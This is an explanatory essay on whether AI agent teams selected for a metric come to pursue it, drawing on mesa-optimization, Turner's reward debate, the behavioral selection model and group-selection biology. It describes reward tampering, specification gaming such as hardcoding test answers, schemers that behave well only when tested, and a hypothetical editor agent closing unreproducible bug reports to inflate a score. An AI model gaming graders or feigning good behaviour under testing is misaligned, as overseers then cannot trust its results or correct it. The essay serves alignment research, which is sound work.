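# Telling the training or search process apart from any optimizer inside a trained team of AI agents

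## What separates an optimizing process from the system it produces?

An AI agent is a language model or other learned policy that acts in steps. It reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a web search or a code runner, reads the result, and acts again. A team is several agents connected by roles and message routes to produce one result. *AgentCo-op* (2026), a paper on assembling such teams, describes two common designs. Each agent may have its own job, or several agents may propose answers to the same question and debate or reconcile them.

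People first designed these teams by hand, but they increasingly leave the design to an automatic process. This outer process changes or chooses teams to raise a metric, such as benchmark accuracy, pass rate or reward. Whatever assigns the metric (unit tests, another model, a person) is the grader. The artifact is the weights, prompts, code and message routes that the outer process produces for people to deploy. A team produced by raising a metric sometimes aims to raise that metric itself, but this does not follow from how it was produced.

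Outer processes come in two main kinds. The first, gradient training, adjusts a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it. The team attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a whole organisation this way, with a chief-executive agent that hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights with different prompts. Every word that any agent produced got the same credit, computed from the whole team's result. Kimi K2.5, by contrast, trained only the agent that directs the others, citing the difficulty of working out which agent deserves credit. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) combines a shared team reward with a local reward for each role. In its team of a coder and a tester, the shared reward is the program's pass rate on trusted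 tests, and the tester also earns reward when a program known to be correct passes the tests it wrote.

Workflow search, the other kind, usually leaves the weights alone and rewrites what surrounds the models. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, put the problem in one line. Given a task T and an evaluation function G, find the workflow

W* = arg max G(W, T),

where W ranges over possible arrangements of language-model calls, their prompts and the code that connects them. The search picks an earlier design, with odds that favour high scorers. A language model edits that design in the light of what previous edits did, the program runs and scores the result, and the cycle repeats. Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, ran this loop for 20 rounds per search, with GPT-5.4 proposing the edits and each candidate attempting 20 puzzles.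 Their artifacts are two files, one of orchestration code and one of prompts. Ordinarily such a search throws away more than 95% of the designs it has scored and returns one. G belongs to the loop, and nothing in the formula requires the winning files to contain G or any mention of a score.

### A team that closes bug reports

A hypothetical software company has 500 old bug reports and a search program that assembles teams of three agents. In each team, a writer drafts a fix, a tester runs it and lists what fails, and an editor reads both and either sends the work back or closes the report. The program tries 200 versions of the team, with different prompts and rules about who reads whose messages, and keeps the one that closes the largest share of the reports.

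Suppose the winner closes 81% of reports, and its editor's prompt includes a rule to close any report whose bug the tester cannot reproduce. A report closed that way counts as much toward the score as one closed by a good fix. The rule is a selected heuristic, meaning a fixed habit that survived because it accompanied high scores but that runs without reference to them. The editor has no information that anyone is computing the share of reports closed, or that it is 81%.

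To say whether a team of AI agents is trying to close as many bug reports as it can, we need to define "trying". The literature on learned optimization proposes a fairly exact definition.

### Optimized, and optimizing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the vocabulary for this distinction. It defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A planning program that compares possible plans and picks the best-rated one qualifies, but an image classifier generally does not, because it computes an answer without such a search, even though training made its error low. On this view, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so good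 results alone can't show whether it is one.

A bottle cap illustrates the difference between an optimizing process and the system it produces. The researcher Daniel Filan published this example and credits it largely to his colleague Abram Demski. A cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, and somebody searched through possible closures to find a shape that would. The cap itself doesn't compare options, so it isn't an optimizer, even though its designer optimized it.

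Filan was criticizing a definition, restated in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, under which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal fares better than it would with the system absent or scrambled. By that definition the cap is an optimizer. So is a person's liver with respect to their bank balance, since they couldn't earn money without it, and so is the server that stores the software company's bug reports. The later note adds that the definition also excludes some real optimizers, and adapts thought experiments from moral philosophy about people who could not have done otherwise. For example, the company might have a tester that searches hard for inputs that break a fix, with an identical tester on standby in case it crashes. If the first tester were removed, the company would find just as many failures, so the definition doesn't count it as an optimizer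 even though it is one.

Hubinger and colleagues call the process that produces a learned system, typically gradient descent, the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose between candidates the base objective. A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that itself runs a search (they give *mesa* as Greek for "below", the counterpart of *meta*), and its mesa-objective is the standard by which that search ranks options. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard happened to do well in training. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to search for doors or for red things, and its behavior in the training mazes doesn't reveal which. Once training ends, the system's choices depend on its internal workings and no longer on the base objective.

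The terms are still current. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) teaches them to newcomers and notes that a mesa-optimizer could arise from plain next-word prediction as well as from reinforcement learning. For teams, the simpler phrase "inner optimizer" is more useful because it can refer to part or all of the artifact. Hubinger and colleagues had in mind a single network that itself runs the search, and they warn against picturing a little agent hidden inside it.

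Unlike the maze agent, the bug-report team consists of language models that a developer had already trained on other metrics before the workflow search began. If the writer compares four possible fixes before choosing one, the workflow search did not create that ability. The writer probably ranks the fixes by a standard that comes from its earlier training and its prompt (for example, "a fix that passes the tests"), and the share of reports closed may play no part in the ranking.

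### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in reply to Hubinger and colleagues, objecting that their definition covers only one of two things people call optimization. It covers selection, in which a process can produce an option, get a score for it, discard it and produce another, and only the final choice matters. The main example is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. The definition leaves out control, for which the main example is a heat-seeking missile. The missile cannot try a left turn, see how that ends and go back, so it has to use its sensor readings to steer the one flight it makes.

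Demski lists several things between the bottle cap and a chess program that the 2019 definition leaves out. A thermostat corrects a temperature with a sensor and a switch. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat, and achieves a good deal with no apparent target represented anywhere inside it. A missile may use a simple model of the world but steer by formula, without any search. The chess program is a controller within the game, since every move is final, but it controls by selection, comparing many moves before it makes one. Demski suspects that things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program, but is still somewhat confused about the distinction between selection and control.

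This rough distinction fits the bug-report team well. The workflow search is selection because it tests 200 designs on the same old reports and keeps one. The surviving team does control because each live report arrives only once, and the team's patch goes into the product, where it may bring back an annoyed reply from a customer. The team might handle this by comparing alternatives, or it might follow a routine with feedback in it, such as sending the fix back whenever a test fails. A team that follows such a routine, much as a thermostat does, could steer quite effectively without being an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues.

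Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* warns against a closely related confusion, between behaviour that reaches an outcome because predictions of that outcome guide it and behaviour that reaches it because a process selected behaviour that happened to lead there. A hacker breaks into a network by prediction, whereas bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by selection. Anyone who mistakes selection for prediction will see intention where there is none and expect the behaviour to carry over to new conditions better than it does. One reader objected that gradient descent hardly looks like selection, since it has no pool of candidates to reject. Another replied that it in effect selects among all the small steps it could take. The inference about teams holds whichever reader is right, because neither adjusting one set of weights nor choosing among 200 designs automatically builds the metric into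 the resulting system.

### Should the definition look inside at all?

Hubinger and colleagues worried about coherent pursuit of an unsafe objective, and they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues add that it would be hard to judge whether a given model is an optimizer without a general and precise definition of the term. *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, treats the definition as an open research problem.

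Alex Flint's alternative defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a wide range of starting states (the basin of attraction) into a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. This definition disregards the system's inner algorithm. Builders working on a house qualify, because if someone knocks out a wall during the night, they rebuild it in the morning. A tree also qualifies, as does a program that converges on the square root of two, because the program will still get there if someone overwrites its current guess. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest. The capped bottle doesn't either, because a water molecule that gets outside has no tendency to go back in.

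This definition is broad. Flint accepts that it covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, and places the ball at the weak end of a scale of robustness. Critics have noted that it also covers a metal bar whose temperature evens out. They have also pointed out that whether a system qualifies can depend on how one chooses to describe its possible states, and that some goals, like travelling as fast as possible, have no target states.

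The behavioural view has a large advantage for teams because nobody has to decipher three language models to apply it. However, it doesn't identify which part of an optimizing system does the optimizing. Flint thinks there is often no fact about this, as with a tree, but an engineer who wants to change what a team aims at has to know where to intervene.

So it helps to have one term for structure and another for behaviour. An "inner optimizer" is something in the artifact that searches among options at run time by an objective of its own. A team is "pursuing the metric" if it steers towards high values of the metric as circumstances change, even when that means giving up what usually accompanied those values. Suppose the company announces that reports closed as "cannot reproduce" no longer count. If the team reads this and drops its old habit without anyone changing the editor's prompt, that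 is some evidence of pursuit. If it carries on as before, the 81% came from the habit.

### The inference, step by step

The tempting argument is short:

1. The outer process optimizes metric M over teams.
2. This team won.
3. So this team optimizes M.

If we replace "teams" with "bottle caps" and M with "holding water in", both premises can be true of an ordinary bottle cap while the conclusion is false. The argument's form is therefore invalid, whatever the facts about a particular team.

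Step 3 might still be true of some team, but it combines claims that can fail separately. The most basic is that there is an inner optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two levels at which optimization can happen. The base optimizer can do it in advance and leave behind a "network of highly-tuned heuristics", or the learned system can do it afresh every time it runs. Heuristics are enough for tic-tac-toe, because simple rules play it perfectly. Either level can produce high scores, so we can't tell from a high score alone where the optimization happened.

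Granting that there is a search, its objective may not be M. Say the editor drafts five replies to each customer and picks the one least likely to bring a complaint. In the 500 old reports, contented customers and closed reports went together, so this did well. The search is real, and what it optimizes is the absence of complaints. (A well-known argument goes further and denies that reward is, in general, what trained systems aim at.)

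The remaining claim is about location, since "this team optimizes" places the optimizer in the team as a whole. In the bug-report case there are four places where one could be, and more than one of them may be occupied at once:

- **The outer process.** The search program compares 200 teams by the share of reports they close. The team it returns follows its prompts, and after deployment nothing compares anything.
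- **One member.** The editor considers several ways of dealing with each report and picks the one most likely to end in closure. The writer and the tester carry out instructions.
- **Each member separately.** The writer looks for the fix that passes most tests, the tester for inputs that break it, the editor for the quickest way to an empty queue. These are three searches with three objectives, and the team has no objective in common.
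- **The interaction between members.** No member has closing reports as its objective, and yet their exchanges steer towards closed reports. A loop that compares several candidate fixes could do this, but it is not the only way.

The outer process can continue after deployment. If the company reruns the search every night on that day's reports, the search and the teams together steer towards closed reports over months, even if no single night's team does. An outside observer who sees the closure rate recover after every product change could easily credit the team with the recovery.

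The local rewards in *Stronger-MAS* alone are not enough to show that the coder and the tester have different objectives, though they make such a split easy to imagine. Inferring it from those rewards would repeat the same mistake at the level of individual agents.

The interaction is the hardest of the four to picture. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) explains it with the actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic's only objective is to predict accurately how much reward an action will bring, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. Neither of them maximizes reward, but together they behave as though they did, because the critic's ratings follow the true reward and the actor follows the ratings. Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as a collective agent when a simpler model, with one goal-directed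 decision-maker in place of several, successfully predicts what the group does. Anything "maximizes" a constant, so they also require the agent's behaviour to differ in at least some circumstances for the label to carry information.

In a team of agents that handles bug reports, a tester could keep notes on which fixes led to closed reports, with the sole objective of predicting closure accurately, and a writer could revise each fix until the tester rates it highly. Together they would optimize for closed reports, though neither agent's instructions would contain that goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls behaviour emergent when the whole shows it and no part does on its own, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that interactions can make a system highly goal-directed even when its members are much simpler. These are arguments that this can happen, and they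 give little reason to expect it of any particular team. The arrangement is also fragile, because if the tester stops updating its notes, the writer will keep revising fixes to suit out-of-date predictions, whether or not reports are still being closed.

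## Does selecting systems by a metric make them pursue it?

Most of the debate on this question concerns single agents trained by reinforcement learning, the form of gradient training in which the metric is a reward for the agent's own attempts. A standard textbook describes the method as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal, and many researchers concluded that a very capable agent trained this way would pursue reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, believed this throughout his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, but later argued against it in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

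Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his running example, a reward optimizer would choose the brain's reward for pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Because the definition concerns only choices, an agent can meet it without representing reward anywhere or running a search. The term is therefore closer to "pursuing the metric" than to "inner optimizer".

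### What reward does to a learner

Suppose a person goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward in the brain. The brain then identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations, a process researchers call credit assignment. This might strengthen the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, the thought that seeing friends will be fun, and the routine for taking out a wallet, even though none of these is about reward.

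Turner makes the same point about a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. He calls reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's pleasant associations. While the robot works, its computations concern trash, such as a rule to reach for whatever its trash detector picks out in the middle of its view. Each button press strengthens those rules. A robot clever enough to understand that the button changes it could seize the button, but its training has never strengthened a decision to do so. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button repeatedly would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons, and less trash would end up in the can.

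That last consideration is weaker than the rest because it assumes that the robot cares about trash in a stable way before it learns about the button. Turner recognized that this order matters. If the robot hits the button by accident early in training, credit assignment will make it more likely to do so again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it.

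Turner argues that selecting agents for reward selects just as strongly for reaching anything that always accompanies reward during training. In Turner's example, which is much like the red doors of Hubinger and colleagues, the only red object is the goal that earns the reward. Selection therefore gives an agent that optimizes for reward no advantage over one that simply heads for red things.

He also offers evolution as a counterexample. It selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes animals pass on, directly or through relatives), but it did not produce animals that try to maximize that fitness. A single counterexample, such as this one or the bottle cap, disproves the general rule that selecting for X yields something that optimizes X. As Turner says, anyone who expects reinforcement learning to produce reward optimizers therefore needs another argument.

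The theorems that seem to contradict Turner assume conditions that don't hold for real learners. Under those conditions, reinforcement learning provably arrives at an optimal policy, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each situation is and passes the value of a rewarding situation back to the situations that lead to it, until even distant ones reflect it. Turner points out that if the conditions held for people, everyone would eventually go and take a sufficiently rewarding drug, even if it were on the far side of the world. Real learners don't explore thoroughly enough to meet the conditions, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

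Turner limited his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which make actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed and do not plan with a model of the world. He expected similar conclusions for most model-based methods, but not for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by construction. He guessed that the key factor is how much of the computation comes from search at run time. He also said he had not yet analysed language models trained first on text and then with reinforcement learning, which is how developers now make most AI agents.

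### The replies

The essayist Gwern Branwen objected that Turner's restriction to model-free methods fails, because a model-free method can produce an agent that plans. Suppose a machine has two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. REINFORCE can train a simple network with no inputs to pull the left lever. If somebody stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left, because that is all it has learned to do. The same method can also train a network that has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards, with the levers being swapped during training. After a later swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, without any change to its weights. It has learned to estimate whether a swap has happened and to act on the estimate.

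The inference also fails in the other direction, because a training algorithm with no model of the world and no plan for getting reward can produce an agent that has both. Gwern compares this to evolution, which cannot plan but produced people who plan how to win at Go.

This is a real gap in Turner's stated scope, but it doesn't refute the argument from the red goal. The network with a memory learned to follow the reward because the reward moved around during training and the network could observe it. If the left lever had always given the reward, a simple habit of pulling it would have scored just as well. The lever task also can't show whether the network is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, because getting the reward is the whole task. The bug-report team resembles the first network because it never sees its closure rate. A version that read the rate every morning would at least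 have access to its metric, as the second network did.

Gwern and Turner also disagreed about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and similar games. Before each move it searches through many continuations, and a trained network estimates how good the resulting positions are. Gwern says that this plainly optimizes reward, because the network only saves the search some work, and enough search would correct the network's errors. Turner replied that a search over learned estimates may aim at something that went with reward in the past, such as winning, and not at the reward signal. The dispute is partly about words, as Turner suspected, because in Go the reward is winning. But if the metric is games won, AlphaZero does pursue it. When ahead in Go, it and similar programs give up territory to make the win safer, even though territory usually accompanies winning, because their reward counts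 the win and ignores the margin.

Steven Byrnes studies what an AI that learned the way the brain does would be like, and his argument assumes agents that plan well. In *Reward button alignment*, he argues that if programmers connect such an agent's reward to a physical button, the agent will generally come to want them to press it, much as a few hits of an addictive drug leave a person wanting more. He thinks this is compatible with Turner's view, since Turner denies that every such agent must want the button pressed, and Byrnes claims only that designers can produce one that does. He also distinguishes wanting the button pressed from wanting reward, just as a hungry person wants food rather than reward. In *Self-dialogue*, his main worry is about a different aim. He expects the agent to learn to value seeming to complete the task, and to learn that getting caught is bad, although its designers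 hoped it would learn that misbehaving is bad.

Another reply is that the people who design reinforcement-learning methods want high reward and would replace a method that didn't deliver it. That is true, and it adds pressure, but it repeats the original inference from selection to pursuit, applied now to training methods. Researchers judge a method by the reward its agents obtain, and an agent with good habits can obtain reward without pursuing it. The researcher who made this reply accepted a narrower version of Turner's claim, that running a policy trained by current methods "does not necessarily result in" a system that acts to maximize the reward function.

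Much of the disagreement goes away once people say whose target they mean. One proposal was to speak of the algorithm's target and the policy's target, and to avoid "the agent's target", which could mean either. A biologist can correctly say that evolution optimizes fitness without implying that people try to maximize theirs. The ambiguity causes trouble even among experts. In a later comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner recounts challenging Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio over a slide at an alignment workshop. A reader suggested that Bengio had meant the training algorithm's target, while Turner meant the trained policy's. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had meant the policy's too.

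### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025, language models were cheating on coding tasks so often that people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) argues that the term "reward hacking" had covered two behaviours since 2016. In reward optimization, an AI tries to raise the reward number for its own sake. It might overwrite its reward function to always return the largest possible integer, or search for whatever input gets the highest score from its reward model. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected answers to the unit tests into a program that should have computed them. Turner thinks nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, which his 2022 essay was not about.

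Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually nudged a Claude model towards editing its own reward function. Turner reports that the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that tampering was rare in that model, but much weaker evidence about reward optimization in general, because an agent can choose its actions for the sake of reward without editing the reward function. Turner acknowledges this and adds that nobody knew how to test reliably why a model acted as it did. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing it in itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) has since introduced a method that changes a model's beliefs about its grader, and found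 that reward-seeking increased on some tasks over an OpenAI training run.

The distinction is not always clear. One reader described an AI that was supposed to minimize a program's running time but overwrote the timer to read zero, which raises the question of whether the timer is part of the reward function. Another reader thought it was not, and compared it to a camera that feeds information to the reward function. On that view, overwriting the timer would be specification gaming. A third reader thought that OpenAI's o3 optimizes reward "in some very weak sense". In this reader's view, o3 seems to want to solve the task, sometimes does strange things that training never explicitly rewarded, and treats as a solution something closer to what is rewarded than to what people intended. This reader doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could.

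Turner did withdraw one argument. In 2022 he argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training to become the main goal, and that early on an agent doesn't know what reward is. But language models have read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts like any others. This is a large concession, because the pizza and trash stories relied on the agent having no concept of reward. It also makes evolution a weaker guide to what is likely, since our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a motive.

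Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. A model may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, come to see itself as a smart AI, and acted accordingly. Giving language models priorities of any kind has also proved easier than he expected, so a developer who wanted a model to put reward first could probably just tell it to.

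He still maintains that reward is not by definition the optimization target and that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings. He also still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He says a published result would prove him wrong if it showed a system that, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, chose reward without doing the task, after standard training with no instructions or demonstrations to do so. The system would also have to pursue the signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

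This test is narrower than his own 2022 definition because it requires the system to go after the signal. Suppose the bug-report team checks every month how the company counts closed reports, and stops making real repairs whenever those repairs no longer count. It never tampers with the counter or lies to anyone. The team certainly pursues the metric, and it looks like a reward optimizer by the 2022 definition, but it would not refute the 2025 prediction.

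### A map of what training selects

Two weeks before Turner's revision, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), which puts the rival views on one diagram. The paper analyzes AIs in terms of cognitive patterns, which are any computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern has a lot of influence if the AI would often act differently without it. One rough way to measure this is to disable the pattern and calculate how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change. A pattern is selected when training increases its influence.

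Some patterns are motivations. A motivation for X pushes a system towards actions expected to lead to X, which could be long-run power or just a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term to predict behaviour, without making any claim about mechanism. They note that one could describe any behaviour with enough narrow motivations.

Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. In outline, the causal graph looks like this:

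actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-run consequences

"Influence in deployment" means that the pattern still shapes what the AI does once people are using it. How strongly training selects a pattern depends on how much the actions it favours add to that influence, which one can trace by following the arrows in the graph. Suppose an AI wants a high reward number in the log files, which are a side branch of the graph. Training strengthens this motivation if the AI can get a high number only by passing the tests. But if the AI can edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, the edit does not strengthen the motivation.

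Three families of motivation do as well as possible on this graph, at least to a first approximation:

- **Fitness-seekers** want influence in deployment itself, or something just upstream of it. Those that want reward are reward-seekers.
- **Schemers** want something downstream, such as long-term power, and go after reward in training because an AI that training has altered or developers have shelved can't get it.
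- **Kludges** are bundles of narrower motives further upstream (pass this kind of test, flatter that kind of judge) that add up to the highest reward on the training tasks.

The graph also shows where Turner's red goal stops being a good model. Reaching the red object was as good as seeking reward because it always earned the reward. In real training, a goal and the reward often diverge because graders make mistakes. Suppose 40 of the company's 500 old reports describe something that isn't a bug, so no repair will ever close them. A team that makes only honest repairs can close at most 460, or 92%. Three other kinds of team can reach 100%: one that wants closures, one that makes honest repairs but habitually writes off whatever it can't reproduce, and one that wants to stay in use for some purpose of its own. A perfect score would rule out a team that makes only honest repairs, but the company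 couldn't tell from the score which of the other three it had.

For the same reason, Mallen and Shlegeris say that the motivations developers intend are generally not the fittest ones. Developers can narrow the gap by correcting the reward. They can also change the instructions during training to request the behavior that is actually rewarded, so that an AI that games a test is at least following instructions.

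The three families behave differently after training. Once "cannot reproduce" closures no longer count, a fitness-seeking team that learns of the change will probably stop making them, while a kludge may continue. A schemer will do whatever keeps it in use until it finds a better way to get what it wants.

Within the first family, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes classic reward-seekers, which want reward on the current episode, from influence-seekers, which want to keep shaping the AI's behaviour even at the cost of reward. Developers could tell them apart with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the AI control of its own reward inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker should accept even if it expects the developers to retrain or reject it afterwards, while an influence-seeker should decline so that it stays undetected. The test works only if the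 AI believes the offer, and training against bad results might teach it to disbelieve such offers.

A third variety cares only about the return on its current action. In basic policy-gradient training the return at step t is

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ discounts later rewards. If the grader gives one reward at the end and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, and this variety behaves exactly like the classic reward-seeker. So even within one family, the score can fail to reveal the aim.

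Whether a reward-seeking agent has reason to help its team can depend on what counts as an episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, even if they come from separate transcripts. In a team like Avalon-M1, where every agent is rewarded for the whole team's result, the entire run is one episode, and a reward-seeking specialist would have good reason to help the other agents. If each role had its own reward, the same specialist might have little reason to help them.

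### What decides between aims that score alike

Turner's argument shows that training a system on reward does not necessarily make it seek reward, but it does not establish how likely reward-seeking is. Olli Järviniemi, who wrote an admiring review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, later worried that readers would take the review to mean that reward-seeking was unlikely. He thinks various forms of it are very likely, and says this is compatible with the essay.

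Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference. The evidence is how well a motivation scores, and the prior is everything else that affects how likely it is. Much of the prior comes from the text an AI system first trained on. Many current systems probably finish reinforcement learning without learning cheats that would have scored well, because they never tried them.

Simplicity favours fitness-seekers and schemers, since one aim that covers every situation may take less of the network to represent than dozens of special ones. Speed favours kludges, because following a habit is quicker than working out what the grader wants. Simply counting possible goals favours schemers over fitness-seekers, since there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward. (One reader objected that such counts prove nothing without an account of which goals neural networks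 find easy to learn.) But a schemer also has to represent reward as only a means to its goal. If it never has occasion to act on that distinction during training, it may lose it and become a reward-seeker.

Developers also influence which motives a released model has, because they test models before release and retrain those that misbehave. An AI that openly grabs reward may therefore score well in training but never reach a customer. Ideally, this testing and retraining selects for the motives developers intended. It could also select for schemers and influence-seekers, which have a reason to behave well when tested.

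The order of learning can matter more than any of these. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) simulates an agent with three ways of thinking. One usually fails. The other two do equally well on the training tasks, but only one of them also does well on other tasks. Training strengthens a way of thinking more when it scores further above average and when the agent already uses it more often. So when two score equally well, the one the agent uses more at the start pulls further ahead. Geodesic ran the simulation from three starting mixtures. The runs were indistinguishable by training performance, but only the run that started with more of the way of thinking that works beyond the training tasks did well on new ones.

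The result changes when one option scores higher than another. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating always succeeds. An agent that starts with little inclination to cheat learns honest work first, but switches to cheating with enough further training. A good starting inclination can therefore permanently decide between aims that score exactly alike, but it only delays the switch when a worse aim scores higher. These are toy models with three options each, and Geodesic does not offer them as proof that language models behave this way.

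*Physics of RL* (2026) uses another toy model to work out when pursuing reward would score better than habit. Each attempt either involves reasoning about the reward or doesn't, and the agent can get better at both kinds. In a single environment, reasoning about reward wins if it starts with an advantage and habits don't improve too fast, or if it improves fast enough to overtake them. Having many environments gives it a further advantage, because working out what a grader rewards may carry over between tasks in a way that a trick for one task does not. In the simulations, reward-seeking took over even when it was very rare at the start, provided there was enough variety in the environments. The rarer it was, the more variety it needed. The result depends on assumptions that nobody has yet checked in real training runs, chiefly that thinking about reward helps on average and carries over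 at least as well as other skills.

Mallen and Shlegeris reason similarly about kludges, which do badly whenever training presents a situation for which they have no habit. But they also think that developers may use so few kinds of reward that one motive for each would be enough. Cadet and colleagues' workflow search, which scored each candidate team on 20 puzzles, had little variety in its rewards. If the same reasoning applies to searches over prompts and code, which neither model covers, a search like that does little to favor teams that are more than collections of good habits.

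## If whole teams are selected, does the team acquire the aim?

Turner's evolutionary counterexample concerned individual animals. A workflow search keeps or discards whole teams, so it might give a team an aim that none of its members has. Biologists have argued for sixty years about the same idea applied to herds, flocks and insect colonies, and they have settled much of it.

The modern debate goes back to George C. Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), which reserved the term "group adaptation" for features that evolved because they benefit the group. A herd of deer can be fast without such an adaptation, simply because fast deer escape more wolves and leave more young. Having a few deer stand watch while the others feed would be a group adaptation if the habit spread because herds with lookouts outlasted herds without them. A company could assemble the equivalent of the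 fast herd by picking the three agents that close the most bug reports when working alone and putting them on a team.

Standing watch is hard to evolve because a deer that never does it gets more to eat than one that does. *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, by the biologist David Sloan Wilson (2024), defends group selection but accepts this point. Selection depends on doing better than one's neighbours, and traits that achieve this are often bad for the group.

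### The condition for calling a group a unit

Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), turned the question into mathematics. They start from the Price equation, which splits the expected change in a gene's frequency p into two parts:

E(Δp) = cov(w_i, p_i) + E[cov(w_ij, p_ij)]

Here w_ij is the expected number of surviving offspring of individual j in group i, scaled so that the population average is 1, and p_ij is how much of the gene that individual carries. The averages for group i are w_i and p_i. The between-group term, cov(w_i, p_i), is positive if groups with more of the gene do better. The within-group term averages, over all groups, how much better carriers do than other members of their own group.

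Gardner and Grafen's condition for treating a group as an adapted unit is that there is no selection within groups. This can happen because the members are clones, so there are no genetic differences to select, or because something represses competition so completely that all members of a group have the same expected success.

They then describe each group as an imaginary agent that chooses its characteristics to maximize its own reproductive success, and use six statements to test whether this description matches what the genes do. One is that if every group is already optimal, no rare new gene can spread. Another is that, conversely, if no gene is changing in frequency and no new one could spread, every group must be optimal. All six statements hold for clones, four hold when competition is repressed, and none holds when members differ in both genes and success.

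The two failures under repressed competition happened because a better group may need two different new genes at once, and nothing ensures that both appear in the same group at the same time. Similarly, in a team of agents, a new format for the tester's notes may be useless until somebody also rewrites the editor's prompt to read it.

The formal link is weaker than the phrase "maximizing agent" suggests. It defines a problem that selection pushes groups towards solving, but doesn't imply that any group has solved it. The basic model also leaves out flexible behaviour, so a group could satisfy all six statements without sensing or computing anything. The arrangement that suppresses competition is a cause of group adaptation, not an example of it. Honeybee workers, for instance, eat eggs laid by other workers, which keeps competition in the hive low, but Gardner and Grafen explain this habit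 by the interests of the individual workers. For a team of AI agents, the corresponding arrangement is usually a scoring rule that the developers wrote.

### Two agents and two scoring rules

Suppose two agents each have their own queue of bug reports. An agent that works only on its own queue closes six reports a day. If it spends part of the day checking the other agent's fixes, it closes two fewer and the other closes four more. Each cell gives the first agent's count, the second agent's count and the total.

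| | Second agent helps | Second agent keeps to its queue |
|---|---|---|
| First agent helps | 8 + 8 = 16 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| First agent keeps to its queue | 10 + 4 = 14 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Whatever the other agent does, helping adds two to the total and takes two from the helper's own count.

Now suppose an outer process has four such teams. One has two helpers, two have one helper each, and one has none, so half of the agents are helpers. If the process copies agents in proportion to their team's total, both members of a team are copied at the same rate, so the within-group term is zero. The between-group term is about +3.6 percentage points, so helpers make up about 54% of the next generation. Helping spreads because it raises the team's total, even though it lowers the helper's own payoff.

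If the process instead copies agents in proportion to the number of reports each one closes, the between-group term is still +3.6 points. But in each mixed team the helper closes four reports and its partner closes ten, which makes the within-group term −10.7 points, so helpers fall to about 43%. If the process keeps copying agents this way and pairs them at random each time, helpers eventually disappear and every team closes 12 reports instead of 16.

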